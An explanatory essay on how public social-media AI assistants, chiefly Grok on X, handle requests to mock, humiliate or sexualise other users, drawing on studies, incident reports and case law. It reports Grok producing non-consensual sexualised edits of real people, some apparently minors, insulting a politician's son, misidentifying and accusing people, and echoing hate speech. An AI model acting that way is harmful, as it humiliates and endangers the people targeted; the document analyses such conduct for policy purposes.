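# How AI assistants should handle requests to publicly mock, humiliate or sexualise other users

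## When one user asks an assistant to target another in public

On some social media platforms, users can tag an AI assistant's account in a public post, and the assistant replies publicly in the same thread. The best-known of these assistants is Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which began answering tags on X in March 2025, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. The search company Perplexity runs a similar account there. Most other assistants on social platforms, including Meta AI on Instagram, talk to one user at a time in private, as Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs note in *Asking Grok* (2026).

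Most people tag a public assistant to ask it something, but some tag it to mock or sexualise another user. For example, a woman posts a holiday photo, and a man she has never met tags the assistant in a reply and asks it to make fun of her looks or edit the photo to show her in a bikini. A few minutes later the result appears below her photo, where she, her friends and anyone else can see it. NPR's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reports that such requests became common on X in late December 2025 and that Grok fulfilled many, but not all, of them. Anyone who builds or runs such an assistant has to decide how it should handle these requests, as well as milder ones and those that target a head of government or a friend who is in on the joke.

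### The parties and the three kinds of request

The man in the example is the *requester*, the user who asks the assistant to act on another person. The woman is the *target*, the real, identifiable person the request is about. The *audience* is everyone who can see the thread, including people who may join in. The *operator* is the company that deploys the assistant and sets its instructions, which for Grok means xAI and its subsidiary X.

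Requesters may want a laugh or a win in an argument, and very often they want an audience for it. In *@GrokSet* (2026), an analysis of 182,707 public threads involving Grok, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues argue that users of a social platform have an identity to manage before an audience, which gives them a motive to argue for show that they would lack in a private chat. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) describe a user who kept asking Grok for the names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19, ten at a time. The user was performing, since nobody needs list after list to settle a question of fact.

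The target usually hasn't asked the assistant for anything. X puts every post that includes a person's username into that person's notifications, so a reply that tags the target reaches them directly. People can untag themselves from a conversation, but by then the reply has been posted. The audience wants to be entertained or informed, and any member of it can tag the assistant again and ask for something worse. The operator wants people to use the product. X's help page advertises Grok as having "a rebellious streak" and answering with "a touch of wit and humor", so the company will not want an assistant that refuses every joke about a person, but it will also want to avoid trouble with regulators.

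A user may ask an assistant to mock, humiliate or sexualise another person. *Mocking* someone means inviting others to laugh at them through words or pictures, such as a limerick about a columnist's failed predictions or a cartoon of a minister with a very long nose. *Humiliating* someone means lowering their standing before others or denying them respect, and it need not be funny. For example, a user might ask the assistant to explain to everyone how stupid a commenter is, or to make a picture of that commenter on all fours wearing a dog's collar. *Sexualising* someone means depicting them sexually, in a written description or an altered photo. When an AI model makes such a depiction of a real person without their consent, researchers call it non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery, or NSII.

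These kinds of request overlap, and the wording is a poor guide to which kind a request is. Bobek and colleagues list "Based on my posts, roast me" as an example of humour and "Could you make this person bald and obese?" as an example of harassment. Both ask for unflattering treatment of a real person, but in the first that person is the one asking. Mei and colleagues saw users ask Grok to reproach someone who had posted hate speech, which Grok typically did. Such a reply is criticism, but it can also be a public dressing-down. Sexualising requests may contain no hostile words. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, found that many asked for a change of clothes or pose, which looks harmless until one knows whose photo is to be changed.

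### What a thread contains

Fontana and colleagues divide each public conversation into a context post, the request and the reply. The context post and the request contain text, usernames and often images, and are the main information a public assistant has to work with. The assistant may also be able to look up more. X says that Grok, for example, can search public posts on X and the wider web, but cannot surface posts from private accounts. X also warns that Grok may "miss some context".

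The assistant is most likely to lack context about the people involved. It can seldom tell from a thread whether the requester and target are strangers, colleagues or brothers who insult each other every day. Nothing in the thread proves anyone's age, and a face in a photo is weak evidence of it. There is also hardly ever any sign of whether the target consented. Fontana and colleagues tried to estimate consent from grammar. In 1,526 conversations where Grok had produced a sexualised image on request, 57 requesters wrote as though they were the person in the picture and 1,469 wrote about somebody else. The researchers rightly treat this as only a proxy, since a user can write "me" under a stranger's photo or "her" about a friend who agreed.

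It is often hard to tell whether someone has a public role. Two annotators in the Delft study had trouble telling private individuals from content creators, and the AI model used for the same task matched the agreed answer only 52% of the time. That model had no web search, which would have helped. But searching for a person is also risky, because an assistant that links a face to an account draws the whole thread's attention to the account holder, whether or not the identification is right. In July 2025 Grok claimed to identify a woman in a video screenshot, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating children's deaths, as NPR reported in *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

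### From a private chat to a public post

Suppose someone asks an assistant for a cruel poem about a colleague. In a private chat, only the requester reads it. The matter may well end there, since people write plenty of angry things they never send. To hurt the colleague, the requester has to copy the poem, open another app and post it under their own name.

When a user makes the request in a public thread, the request itself is already public. The assistant replies from its own account, where anyone following the conversation can see it. In data from Bobek and colleagues, the median delay before a reply was 2.68 minutes. The requester can't read the reply and reconsider before it is posted. A refusal is also public, and a badly worded one can repeat the insult the assistant declined to write.

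With sexualised images the gap between the two settings is wider. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that such an image used to take:

1. get a capable tool, typically a "nudifier" app or website;
2. find a photo of the target and upload it;
3. generate the image in private;
4. distribute it through some other channel.

Each step took the maker some effort, and there was a gap between making the image and posting it when nobody else had seen it. On X, the tool is built into the platform, the photo is often already in the thread, and generating the image also publishes it, so a user can complete all four steps with one post.

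This account is convincing for images, though the step that matters most is distribution, which Grok changed. The editing was already possible elsewhere, since Google's and OpenAI's image tools can also put real people in bikinis, as NPR noted. Axios' *Grok's bikini-clad images raise legal red flags* likewise called Grok unique among chatbots in posting many of its images to a public feed. An operator can also restore a step. In January 2026 X began to restrict image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, though a subscription fee does not establish who is in the photo.

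The argument is much weaker for text, because anyone could post insults long before Grok existed. But the assistant adds a second voice with some standing. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often call on Grok as an authoritative arbiter of disputes, so an insult from its account can sound like a verdict.

Most of these replies reach few people. The median Grok reply in the sample of Bobek and colleagues drew 44 impressions and no likes. Mei and colleagues, checking after 48 hours, found that half the replies had 20 views or fewer, while the posts that opened the same threads had a median of 39,304. The mean was 147 views per reply, so a minority reach many more people. Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention. That seems fair when a user wants to know where a surname comes from. For the target of a reply, though, who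 sees it matters more than how many people do, and the twenty viewers may be people who follow her.

### Specifications, system prompts and filters

Developers and operators can influence what the assistant posts at several points. The earliest is the *behaviour specification*, a document in which a developer states how its models should behave. It has most of its effect before any user tags the assistant, because a developer can train the model towards it and test the model against it. The resulting behaviour carries over to wherever the model is used, including private chats and public threads.

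The *system prompt* is a set of instructions from the operator that the model receives with each request, before any user message. The operator can rewrite it in an afternoon without retraining the model, and it is the natural place to tell the model that it is answering in public. Grok's developer, which now publishes its code under the name SpaceXAI, keeps an open collection of prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X.

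In July 2025, xAI blamed a run of offensive replies from Grok on a few lines in its system prompt, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. They included instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The company wrote that these lines led Grok to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech. Neither instruction mentions insults, and matching a user's tone is reasonable in a private chat. But in a *pile-on*, where many people turn on one person within an hour, matching the tone means the assistant joins the attack.

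A *platform filter* is separate software that checks a request before it reaches the model, or the output before it is posted, and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. A filter that checks only the words of a request can't detect that an ordinary-sounding change of clothes involves a stranger's photo. Fontana and colleagues therefore call for checks before publication that examine the whole conversation, including the source image and the output, to assess whether an edit sexualises a real person. In a private chat, only the requester sees an image that gets past the filter, and they must choose to spread it. In a public thread, the output check is the last chance to stop the image before the target can see it. After that, the image can only be reported and removed.

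### What people mostly use public assistants for

Abuse makes up a small share of the interactions in which people tag Grok. Mei and colleagues classified 41,735 English-language interactions from August to November 2025, allowing more than one label for each. About 51% involved a search for information, 21.7% fact-checking and 12.4% something creative. In the 169,137 exchanges that Bobek and colleagues collected between March and May 2025, requests for information or verification made up 54.4%, humour 9.9% and harassment 0.4%. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 0.09% of the Grok replies that Migliarini and colleagues tested.

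Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, studied users who call on Grok to correct a false claim instead of confronting its author themselves, and found that these corrections drew fewer personal attacks. A rule that kept public assistants out of every dispute would lose this benefit.

The low figures for abuse need to be read with care. The harassment label in *Asking Grok* includes insults that users aimed at Grok itself, such as "How can you be this dumb?", so it does not count only abuse of other users. It may also miss cases, because each prompt could carry only one label and image requests had their own category. Migliarini and colleagues call their rate a lower bound, since moderators may have removed the worst replies before the data was collected. All three datasets end before X rolled out image editing through Grok in December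 2025. In the later Delft sample, from February and March 2026, 51,477 of 2,039,067 conversations (about 2.5%) contained an image that Grok had generated. Sexualised depictions of real people made up roughly 3% of the image conversations that the researchers could analyse.

Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025, and Grok answered about 62% of such posts over their whole study. If 0.4% of the answered posts were harassment, that would be about 17,000 or 18,000 in a week. The estimate is crude because it applies a rate from the spring to an unusually busy week in the summer, and the label's faults affect it too. More than a third of posts calling on Grok get no reply, and usage limits are a likely cause in some cases. Because unanswered requests are common on X, an assistant could ignore an abusive one without drawing attention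 to it.

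## The person targeted: identity, public role and consent

Whether an assistant should fulfil a request about someone depends a good deal on who that person is and whether they consented. A joke that is fair about a minister can be cruel about a student, and an edit that a model requests of her own photo is abuse when a stranger requests it without her consent.

### Who could recognise the target

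A target is *identifiable* if at least one person who may see the reply could work out who they are. Often the person who matters is someone the target knows, such as an employer or a former husband. Such a reply can hurt a teacher if her pupils recognise her, even if strangers can't.

For the same reason, the assistant shouldn't base its decision on whether it recognises the target. Famous people appear most often in training data, so AI models recognise their names and faces best. An assistant that protected only the people it recognised would protect film stars but not private people such as teachers.

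People can recognise a target by name, handle, face or context. A full name may not be enough, since "John Smith" identifies nobody until the requester adds where he works. A handle is more exact because it leads to one account, and being targeted by handle can hurt someone who posts under a pseudonym and has friends and a reputation there. Anyone who has seen the target's face before can recognise it. Acquaintances can also recognise someone from contextual details, such as a tattoo, a living room or the date of a wedding.

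A face can also lead people to the wrong person. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists a case from Minneapolis in January 2026 in which Grok generated false "unmasked" images of an agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The invented face reportedly led users to misidentify and harass someone. So an assistant shouldn't try to name the person in a photo to find out whether they are identifiable. It can assume that a photo of a real person shows someone other people know.

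Some cases are less clear:

- **A cropped photo.** A user crops a woman's picture below the chin and asks for a sexualised edit. If the original is further up the thread, the crop hides nothing. If it isn't, her friends may still know the tattoo or the balcony, and they are the people she would least like to see the result. The assistant should treat her as identifiable.
- **A nickname.** "Big Dave from accounts" means nothing to most of X, but it means a great deal to Dave's forty colleagues. The requester also chose to post in public, presumably because someone there would get the joke.
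- **A small group.** A joke about accountants doesn't land on any accountant in particular. A joke about the three women who run the bakery on the high street lands on each of them. No number marks the boundary, but the assistant can ask whether a member of the group could reasonably say "that's about me".
- **A dead person.** The dead can be identifiable, though nothing can distress them and they can't consent. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment*, the company's policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, excludes people who died before 1900. That date is arbitrary but sensible, since nobody alive remembers anyone who died in 1899. A limerick about Napoleon has no living target. A limerick about a man who died on Tuesday, posted under his daughter's tribute to him, is really aimed at her.

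How sure the assistant needs to be that a person can't be identified depends on what the user wants. If someone posts a photo of a stranger's feet in socks and sandals, a joke about the socks does no harm even if a relative recognises the wearer.

### From private individual to head of state

Most people would accept that users may mock a president's speech more freely than a stranger's wedding dress. The hard cases are the people in between, such as a head teacher, a local campaigner, a streamer with a modest following or a politician's brother. American defamation law and Meta's policy both have rules meant to classify such people.

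The legal categories come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman, and a magazine falsely called him a communist. Under earlier case law, public officials and public figures could win damages only by proving "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The court held that Gertz was not a public figure.

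The judgment distinguishes people so powerful and influential that they are public figures for all purposes from those who have "thrust themselves to the forefront of particular public controversies". Lawyers call the second group *limited-purpose public figures*. Everyone else is a private individual, and states may let them recover damages more easily, as long as the publisher was at fault in some way. Gertz was well known in some circles, but the U.S. Supreme Court looked at his role in the controversy that led to the libel and held that taking on a client did not make him a public figure.

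The U.S. Supreme Court gave two reasons for protecting private people more than public figures. Private people have less access to the media to correct a falsehood, and they haven't accepted the exposure that comes with a public role. The court also declined to treat private people like public figures whenever the topic was of general interest, partly because judges would have had to decide case by case which topics qualified. A public assistant would face the same difficulty and have only seconds to decide.

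Gertz is useful here because it distinguishes public figures from private individuals. The case concerned false statements of fact, so it can't settle whether an assistant should post an insult or edit a photo.

Meta counts someone as a public figure if they hold or are running for state or national office, have over a million followers or receive "substantial news coverage". It also has a middle category, the *limited scope public figure*, for people known mainly for activism or journalism and people who became famous involuntarily. Meta protects everyone from the worst abuse, including derogatory sexualised images. It gives limited scope figures and private adults more protection, such as a ban on comparing them to vermin. It also removes insults to a private adult's character, but only if that person reports them.

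The two schemes would probably sort some typical targets as follows:

| Target | Gertz | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Public official | Public figure |
| Singer with five million followers | Public figure for all purposes | Public figure |
| Resident who leads a campaign against a new road | Public figure on the subject of the road | Limited scope public figure |
| Streamer with 80,000 followers | Depends on the controversy | Private adult, unless the news covers them heavily |
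| Passenger whom someone films crying on a train | Private individual | Private adult, or limited scope if the clip makes them famous |

Meta's scheme relies largely on things a moderator can look up, which makes sense for a company that handles billions of posts. But it may count a creator with 990,000 followers as a private adult, the same as a nurse with 90. The *Gertz* approach is harder to automate but suits a single reply better, because it depends on what the joke is about. Users can mock a council candidate's promise of weekly bin collections, but she hasn't made her divorce a public matter.

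Relying on targets to report insults is a poor fit for a public assistant. A platform can reasonably wait for a complaint before removing one user's insult to another, since the two may be friends. But when an operator's own assistant is about to write the insult, the operator has to decide whether to allow it before the target has seen anything.

### Going viral for a day

On social media, an unknown person can become the subject of discussion by millions of people within a day. The court in *Gertz* thought that truly involuntary public figures "must be exceedingly rare". Sudden fame is no longer rare, but the court's reasoning still applies because it depends on the role a person has taken up rather than the number of people watching.

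How the person went viral matters. Someone who posts a foolish opinion about cooking pasta has offered that opinion to the public, so users can laugh at it, but the person hasn't offered their weight, children or employer for ridicule. A passenger who goes viral for crying on a train hasn't offered anything. Someone who goes viral by accident and then sells T-shirts about it has taken on a small public role, so jokes about the T-shirts are fair.

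In October 2021, Insurance Journal (2021) reported that Facebook would begin to count activists and journalists as "involuntary" public figures, because they are in the public eye for their work and not their personas. Meta's current policy extends the idea to anyone who becomes famous involuntarily. In a case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, a user had joked about a woman's injuries from a violent attack and implied that she deserved them. Meta told the board that she was a limited scope public figure and that the post broke its rules. News coverage had made her known, but she kept most of a private person's protection.

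An assistant that judges how famous someone is by searching for them could mistake a private person for a celebrity during a pile-on, when thousands of posts about them suddenly appear and they most need protection. The assistant would do better to check what the person was known for before the pile-on began.

### José Ramón López Beltrán

A dispute in Mexico shows how mixed a person's status can be. In January 2026 a user asked Grok to respond to an X post by José Ramón López Beltrán, the eldest son of Andrés Manuel López Obrador, Mexico's president from 2018 to 2024. According to Ground News' *Accusa López Beltrán to Ai of 'Automated Harassment'*, a page of press summaries, Grok called López Beltrán a "nepo baby" and a hypocrite who defended Mexico's sovereignty from a mansion in Houston while living on public money. He said this was "neither criticism nor debate" but "automated harassment",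 and demanded an apology from X and Musk.

The OECD's *AI System Grok on X Generates Insults Against Mexican Ex-President's Son*, an entry in its AI incident monitor, lists dozens of Mexican headlines about the dispute. According to one, Grok called the son "gordo inútil", roughly "useless fat man". Another outlet called the reply satire, and a third reported that his complaint had set off more jokes and memes.

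López Beltrán didn't choose his father, and the connection has exposed him to abuse. In February 2024 he said that someone had published his phone number online and that he had received threats and insults, as the Associated Press' *Mexican politics are getting ugly* (2024) reported. If he were known only for his surname, he would have a strong claim to be treated as a private person.

But he has also entered public arguments by choice. When journalists revealed that he had lived in a house belonging to a former executive of Baker Hughes, a company linked to the state oil firm Pemex, users attacked him on Twitter. He replied there that supporters of a former president were running a "dirty war", and suggested that Musk start by cleaning up Twitter in Mexico, according to Infobae (2022). El Universal's *Hijo de AMLO acusa a oposición de simulaciones tras video de Monreal* describes him accusing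 two opposition parties of trickery and saying that being López Obrador's son gave him a clear view of the movement his father led. In July 2026, after the dispute with Grok, he argued on X with the businessman Ricardo Salinas Pliego over corruption allegations and told him to take his complaints to the legal authorities, as Mendoza (2026) reported in *José Ramón López Beltrán reclama a Salinas Pliego por acusaciones de corrupción*.

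Under the *Gertz* approach, he is probably a limited-purpose public figure for Mexican party politics and the parts of his own life that bear on it. That makes part of Grok's reply defensible, because he had posted about politics and the jibe about defending sovereignty from Houston is a comment on his position. The claim that he lives on public money is a factual accusation, which needs evidence however public a figure he is. The insult about his body is unrelated to anything he made public.

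Meta's policy leads to much the same split. It protects private adults from claims about their character, such as "hypocrite", if they report them, but it does not protect public figures from such claims. It does protect even public figures from "statements of inferiority about physical appearance" if the poster purposefully exposes them to the insult, and a reply to the target's own post would seem to do that. So the assistant would need to decide whether López Beltrán was a public figure before calling him a hypocrite, but it could have left out "fat" without deciding that.

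### How reliably anyone can judge public role

López Beltrán is at least easy to look up, but even careful human readers often disagree about less prominent people. Fontana and colleagues had two annotators independently label 200 randomly chosen targets of sexualised images, and used a statistic called *kappa* to measure how well the two agreed.

Kappa corrects for luck. Two people who label at random will sometimes pick the same label, and if one label is very common they will do so often. The formula is:

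kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The annotators also judged whether an AI model had named public figures correctly. They agreed 90.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.530 because both said "correct" so often that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. The calculation is (0.906 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.53.

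Annotators agreed more closely on the target's perceived gender (kappa 0.913) than on the target's public role (kappa 0.441). If they used each label about as often as it appears in the study's full results, they agreed on gender for about 97% of targets and on public role for about 56%.

The annotators chose among six roles. Two of their most frequent disagreements were over whether someone was a private individual or a content creator, and whether someone was a private individual or an adult creator. An assistant following a rule based on public status would need to make both distinctions. It may not need to tell a celebrity from a content creator, so mistakes there would matter little.

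The AI model showed the same gap, with 52% accuracy on public role compared with 99.5% on perceived gender. Web search would help, but mostly with well-documented people. A woman with few search results may be private, or she may perform under another name. A better model also can't clarify categories that two people still find unclear after discussing them.

The errors also affect the study's finding that 22.7% of targets were private individuals. Fontana and colleagues consider this figure conservative because some people in the other categories may be private too. That is plausible, but with labels this unreliable, the figure could also be too high.

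A rule therefore shouldn't rest much on public status, though status can reasonably widen what an assistant may say about a person's public conduct. When the assistant is unsure, it should treat the target as private, because wrongly treating someone as public does much more harm. An assistant that mistakes a private citizen for a public figure may humiliate her in front of everyone she knows. If it mistakes a town councillor for a private citizen, the user loses a joke about parking, and can get it back by pointing to her page on the council's website.

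Public status should never justify sexualised images either. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Grok's victims ranged from OnlyFans stars to a deputy prime minister. Holding office exposes a politician to jokes about her budget, but only her consent could justify an image of her in a bikini, and holding office is not evidence that she gave it.

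### What counts as consent

People can make fun of a finance minister's budget without her consent. Consent matters when the target's public role doesn't justify the request, which is the case for most mockery of private people and all sexualised depictions. The target themselves must consent to the specific kind of treatment and the audience, and they can withdraw that consent later.

*Requests about oneself* are the easiest to handle when they concern text. If a user asks the assistant to roast their own posts, it can check that the same account wrote the posts and made the request. Photos are harder because people often post pictures of friends, children and former partners, so a photo on the requester's account may not show the requester.

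The wording of a request is therefore only weak evidence of consent. Given the Delft count of 57 first-person and 1,469 third-person requests, most of those images were very likely non-consensual, but the count can't establish whether the person in any particular image consented.

The wording of a request would become an even less reliable sign of who is pictured if an assistant acted on it. Grok sexualised people even when requesters described them as somebody else, so requesters had little reason to pretend to be the person pictured. If they had to write "me" to get an image, far more than 57 people would write it.

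A friend's claim that "she won't mind" is evidence of what the friend thinks, or wants the assistant to think. It may be enough for a gentle joke about her lateness, but not for anything that would hurt her if the claim were false. If she is on the platform and doesn't mind, she can tag the assistant herself in a few seconds.

A target who joins in a joke has accepted that joke at most. People often laugh along because objecting in front of an audience would make things worse. Gold reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that Musk reposted images in which Grok had put him in a bikini, which is good evidence that he didn't mind them. He also reposted one of Bill Gates, but Musk's good humour about his own pictures isn't evidence that Gates didn't mind.

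*Adult creators who invite edits* of their own pictures give the clearest public consent. Gold cites the AI-detection company Copyleaks, which found that the wave of sexualised images on X may have begun with adult creators who asked Grok for such pictures of themselves as marketing. Almost at once, users made similar requests about women who had never appeared to consent. A creator's invitation covers only the picture she posted and the kind of edit she asked for, not her other photos or other women.

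Her occupation alone isn't an invitation either. An assistant that treated all adult creators as willing would also treat some private women as willing, because even the Delft annotators often disagreed about who was a creator and who was a private woman. An operator may decide that sorting real invitations from false ones isn't worth the risk. xAI's acceptable-use policy, as Gold quotes it, forbids "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", and that wording makes no exception for a creator's own likeness.

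Withdrawing consent should require much less proof than giving it. Suppose a man asks for a roast and enjoys the first few replies, then asks the assistant to stop when strangers begin requesting harsher ones. He shouldn't have to give a reason. The assistant should stop for every requester in the thread, and the operator should delete its earlier replies if he asks. If someone else falsely claims that he wants it to stop, the audience misses a few jokes. A false claim of consent can do the target far more harm, and deleting the replies doesn't remove the copies that people have saved.

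### Minors

This reasoning about consent doesn't apply to the sexualisation of minors. A minor can't consent to it, a parent can't consent on their behalf, and fame makes no difference. An assistant should refuse to make a sexualised edit of a sixteen-year-old's photo, even if she asks for it herself.

Public role still matters to some extent in other kinds of request. For example, a critic can call a child actor's performance wooden. But Meta gives everyone under 18 extra protection whatever their status, and gives private minors the most, on the grounds that bullying can affect minors more. That is a good reason for an assistant to go easy even on a fifteen-year-old who asks to be roasted, since classmates may be reading.

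In practice, it is hard to tell who is a minor. Gold reports that the non-profit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, and found that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can build checks that scan an image for a child and make the model more cautious, but that these checks slow responses, use more computation and sometimes block harmless requests. Those drawbacks are easy to accept for sexualised edits, because a twenty-year-old who is sometimes refused for looking seventeen loses little.

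## Satire, ridicule and harassment

When Grok insulted José Ramón López Beltrán, one outlet called the reply satire and he called it harassment. *Ridicule* means mockery. *Satire* is ridicule or exaggeration that makes a recognisable comment on conduct, ideas or power. *Harassment* is unwanted conduct aimed at a person that a reasonable person would find distressing, often because it is repeated or comes from many people. The reply could have been both, because whether a joke is satire depends on the point it makes, and whether it is harassment depends on how it treats the target.

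### Cruel satire and funny harassment

*A Definition of Satire (And Why a Definition Matters)* (Declercq, 2018) argues that satire sets out both to critique and to entertain. Critique here means moral opposition to something the satirist sees as a social wrong, backed by some analysis of what is wrong with it. The comedian John Oliver did this in a long television segment on FIFA, the world football body, when he called a stadium that nobody would use after the World Cup "the world's most expensive bird toilet". The panel on the BBC's *Mock the Week* covered FIFA mostly with puns on its president's name. One of the show's producers described it as "jokes about politicians being fat and ugly". Declercq calls this kind of comedy pseudo-satire.

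Pseudo-satire is often harmless, and an assistant needn't refuse to write a limerick about a minister's long nose just because it makes no point. But people also use the word "satire" to excuse cruelty. When the comedian Frankie Boyle told jokes about a celebrity's disabled son, the broadcaster defended them as "satirical comment" on people who live their lives in the media. A user who tags an assistant to request an insult can defend it in the same way.

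Real satire can be cruel too. Declercq's starkest example is *Die Brennessel*, a Nazi magazine whose antisemitic work he regards as both true satire and morally flawed. In *Satire and Stability*, Fox (2023) prefers to define satire more narrowly, as exposing someone or something as unfit for the authority it holds. On this view, people can make fun of the poor and weak but can't satirise them. Fox sees a difficulty with satirists who wrongly believe that a vulnerable group secretly has immense power, which is what the Nazis claimed about Jews. He leaves open whether their work is bad satire or not satire at all.

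Declercq's definition is more useful for an assistant because it separates whether a joke makes a point from whether it wrongs anyone. If satire were harmless by definition, the assistant would have to decide whether a joke wrongs anyone before it could call the joke satire.

Harassment can be funny. Philosophers disagree about whether a joke's immorality can add to its humour. Myers (2023), in *It's Okay to Laugh at Fat Bastard*, argues that it sometimes can, and quotes the philosopher Daniel Jacobson, who thought that what is funny about dubious jokes is often "just what makes them offensive". If they are right, laughter is not evidence that a joke was fair to its target.

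### What the courts have decided

Judges in the United States and Europe have had to decide how cruel speech can be before the law can punish it. They had human authors in mind, so their tests don't fully cover jokes written by a machine.

In November 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* printed a fake advertisement for the liqueur Campari. Real Campari adverts had celebrities talk about their "first time", meaning their first taste of the drink. The fake one had Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, describe drunken incest with his mother in an outhouse. *Hustler* labelled it in small print as a parody not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably believe the parody, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988).

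Under the court's test, a public figure can't recover damages for distress over such a caricature unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher made with actual malice. Falwell had argued that the law should punish speech that is outrageous and intended to hurt. Chief Justice William Rehnquist conceded that the parody was "at best a distant cousin" of the great political cartoons. But he doubted that any principled standard could separate them, and he was sure that "outrageous" was not such a standard, because jurors could use it to punish whatever offended their tastes.

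This test depends on readers knowing they are reading a joke. *Hustler* listed the advert as fiction on its contents page. A public assistant posts jokes from the same account it uses for factual answers, so someone who sees an invented confession there, perhaps in a screenshot without the request, has more reason to believe it. It also isn't clear whose knowledge counts towards actual malice when a model invents a claim. The ruling doesn't cover private targets.

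European judges have been more divided. In 1998 the Vienna Secession, an artists' association, showed a painting by Otto Mühl of 34 people, many of them public figures, in sexual positions. Mühl painted the naked bodies and used newspaper photos for the heads, some with black bars over the eyes. One of the people shown, Mr Meischberger, a member of parliament for the right-wing Austrian Freedom Party, persuaded an Austrian court to ban the association from showing the work again. The European Court of Human Rights held by four votes to three in *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007) that the ban violated freedom of expression.

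The majority treated the painting as a caricature, since the bodies were unrealistic and nobody could think the scene showed real events. They thought the painting concerned Meischberger's standing as a politician more than his private life, and that it could be a counter-attack on a party whose members had criticised Mühl's art. They also objected that the ban had no limit in time or place.

Judge Loucaides dissented because he could find no message in the painting. He thought an image wasn't satirical if the observer couldn't detect "a meaningful attack or criticism", whatever the artist intended. Judges Spielmann and Jebens were willing to accept that the painting conveyed a message through satire, but held that it violated Meischberger's dignity and used his photograph without his consent. They cited a 1987 German decision on cartoons that showed a politician as a pig copulating with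 another pig in judge's robes. The German court accepted that the cartoons were art but refused to protect them. The two judges also quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who would deny protection to a magazine that used a computerised image to show a celebrity naked, even as a parody.

Loucaides's test seems easy to apply to a machine author because it depends on what observers can see, not on what anyone meant. The result depends heavily on the observer, however, since he found no satire in a painting where the six other judges were prepared to see some. The majority relied on the painter having a quarrel of his own and on the bodies being impossible to mistake for real ones, and an AI edit usually has neither feature. A photorealistic version of the same scene would have been much harder to defend under their reasoning.

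In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what state of mind prosecutors must prove to convict someone of making threats. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met, including one that told her to die. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but he kept opening new accounts. She stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. A Colorado jury convicted him after the trial court asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must also show at least *recklessness*, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence.

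Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people who are unsure what the law prohibits will otherwise avoid saying things it allows. Justice Amy Coney Barrett disagreed, arguing that a threat does the same harm whatever its author was thinking, and that a reasonable listener who knows the tone, the audience and the earlier exchange can tell a threat from hyperbole.

Barrett's approach works better for an AI author. Nobody has an accepted way to show that a language model consciously disregarded a risk, and Kagan's reason for requiring such proof hardly applies, since fear of prosecution won't stop an assistant from discussing politics. An operator might make the assistant too timid, but that is a reason to write the rule well rather than to investigate the model's state of mind. *Counterman* also covers only threats of violence, which most mockery doesn't contain.

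The UK's *Protection from Harassment Act 1997* is closer to what happens in a public thread. It prohibits a *course of conduct* that amounts to harassment of another person if the person responsible knows or ought to know that it does. They ought to know if a reasonable person with the same information would think so. They have a defence if their conduct was reasonable in the circumstances. Under section 7, harassment includes causing alarm or distress, conduct includes speech, and a course of conduct against one person requires at least two occasions.

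Nobody has to prove that the harasser meant any harm, so the test doesn't depend on a model's intent. Counting the occasions is harder. If fifty users each ask an assistant once to insult the same woman, each user has acted only once, but the assistant's account has insulted her fifty times. Section 7 treats someone who aids or procures another person's conduct as sharing in it, but Parliament had people helping other people in mind. According to Card and Molloy (2016), in *Protection from harassment or stalking*, a company can be a defendant in a criminal case under the Act, so a court might count all fifty replies together.

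The phrase "the same information" causes another problem. An assistant that handles each request separately has no record of the other forty-nine, so it treats its reply as a single joke. The operator knows about the others, or could easily find out, and can tell the assistant how many replies about that person the assistant has posted in the past day.

### Five markers and their exceptions

An assistant can't examine each request as thoroughly as a court would, but it can check a few things that mattered in these cases. The most useful check is whether the joke is about something the person did, such as how they voted or ran a company. Jokes about a person's body, grief or *protected traits* (characteristics such as race or disability that discrimination law covers) usually aren't.

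Political cartoonists are a counterexample, because they have always drawn bodies. Rehnquist gave the examples of Abraham Lincoln's gangling posture, Theodore Roosevelt's teeth, and Franklin Roosevelt's jaw and cigarette holder. But a cartoonist often uses the jaw to show readers who the man is, and makes the joke about his policies. The assistant can therefore check what would be left of a joke without the physical trait. A cartoon about Franklin Roosevelt's budget would still be about his budget without the jaw, but taking "fat" out of Grok's "useless fat man" would have left only the insult "useless".

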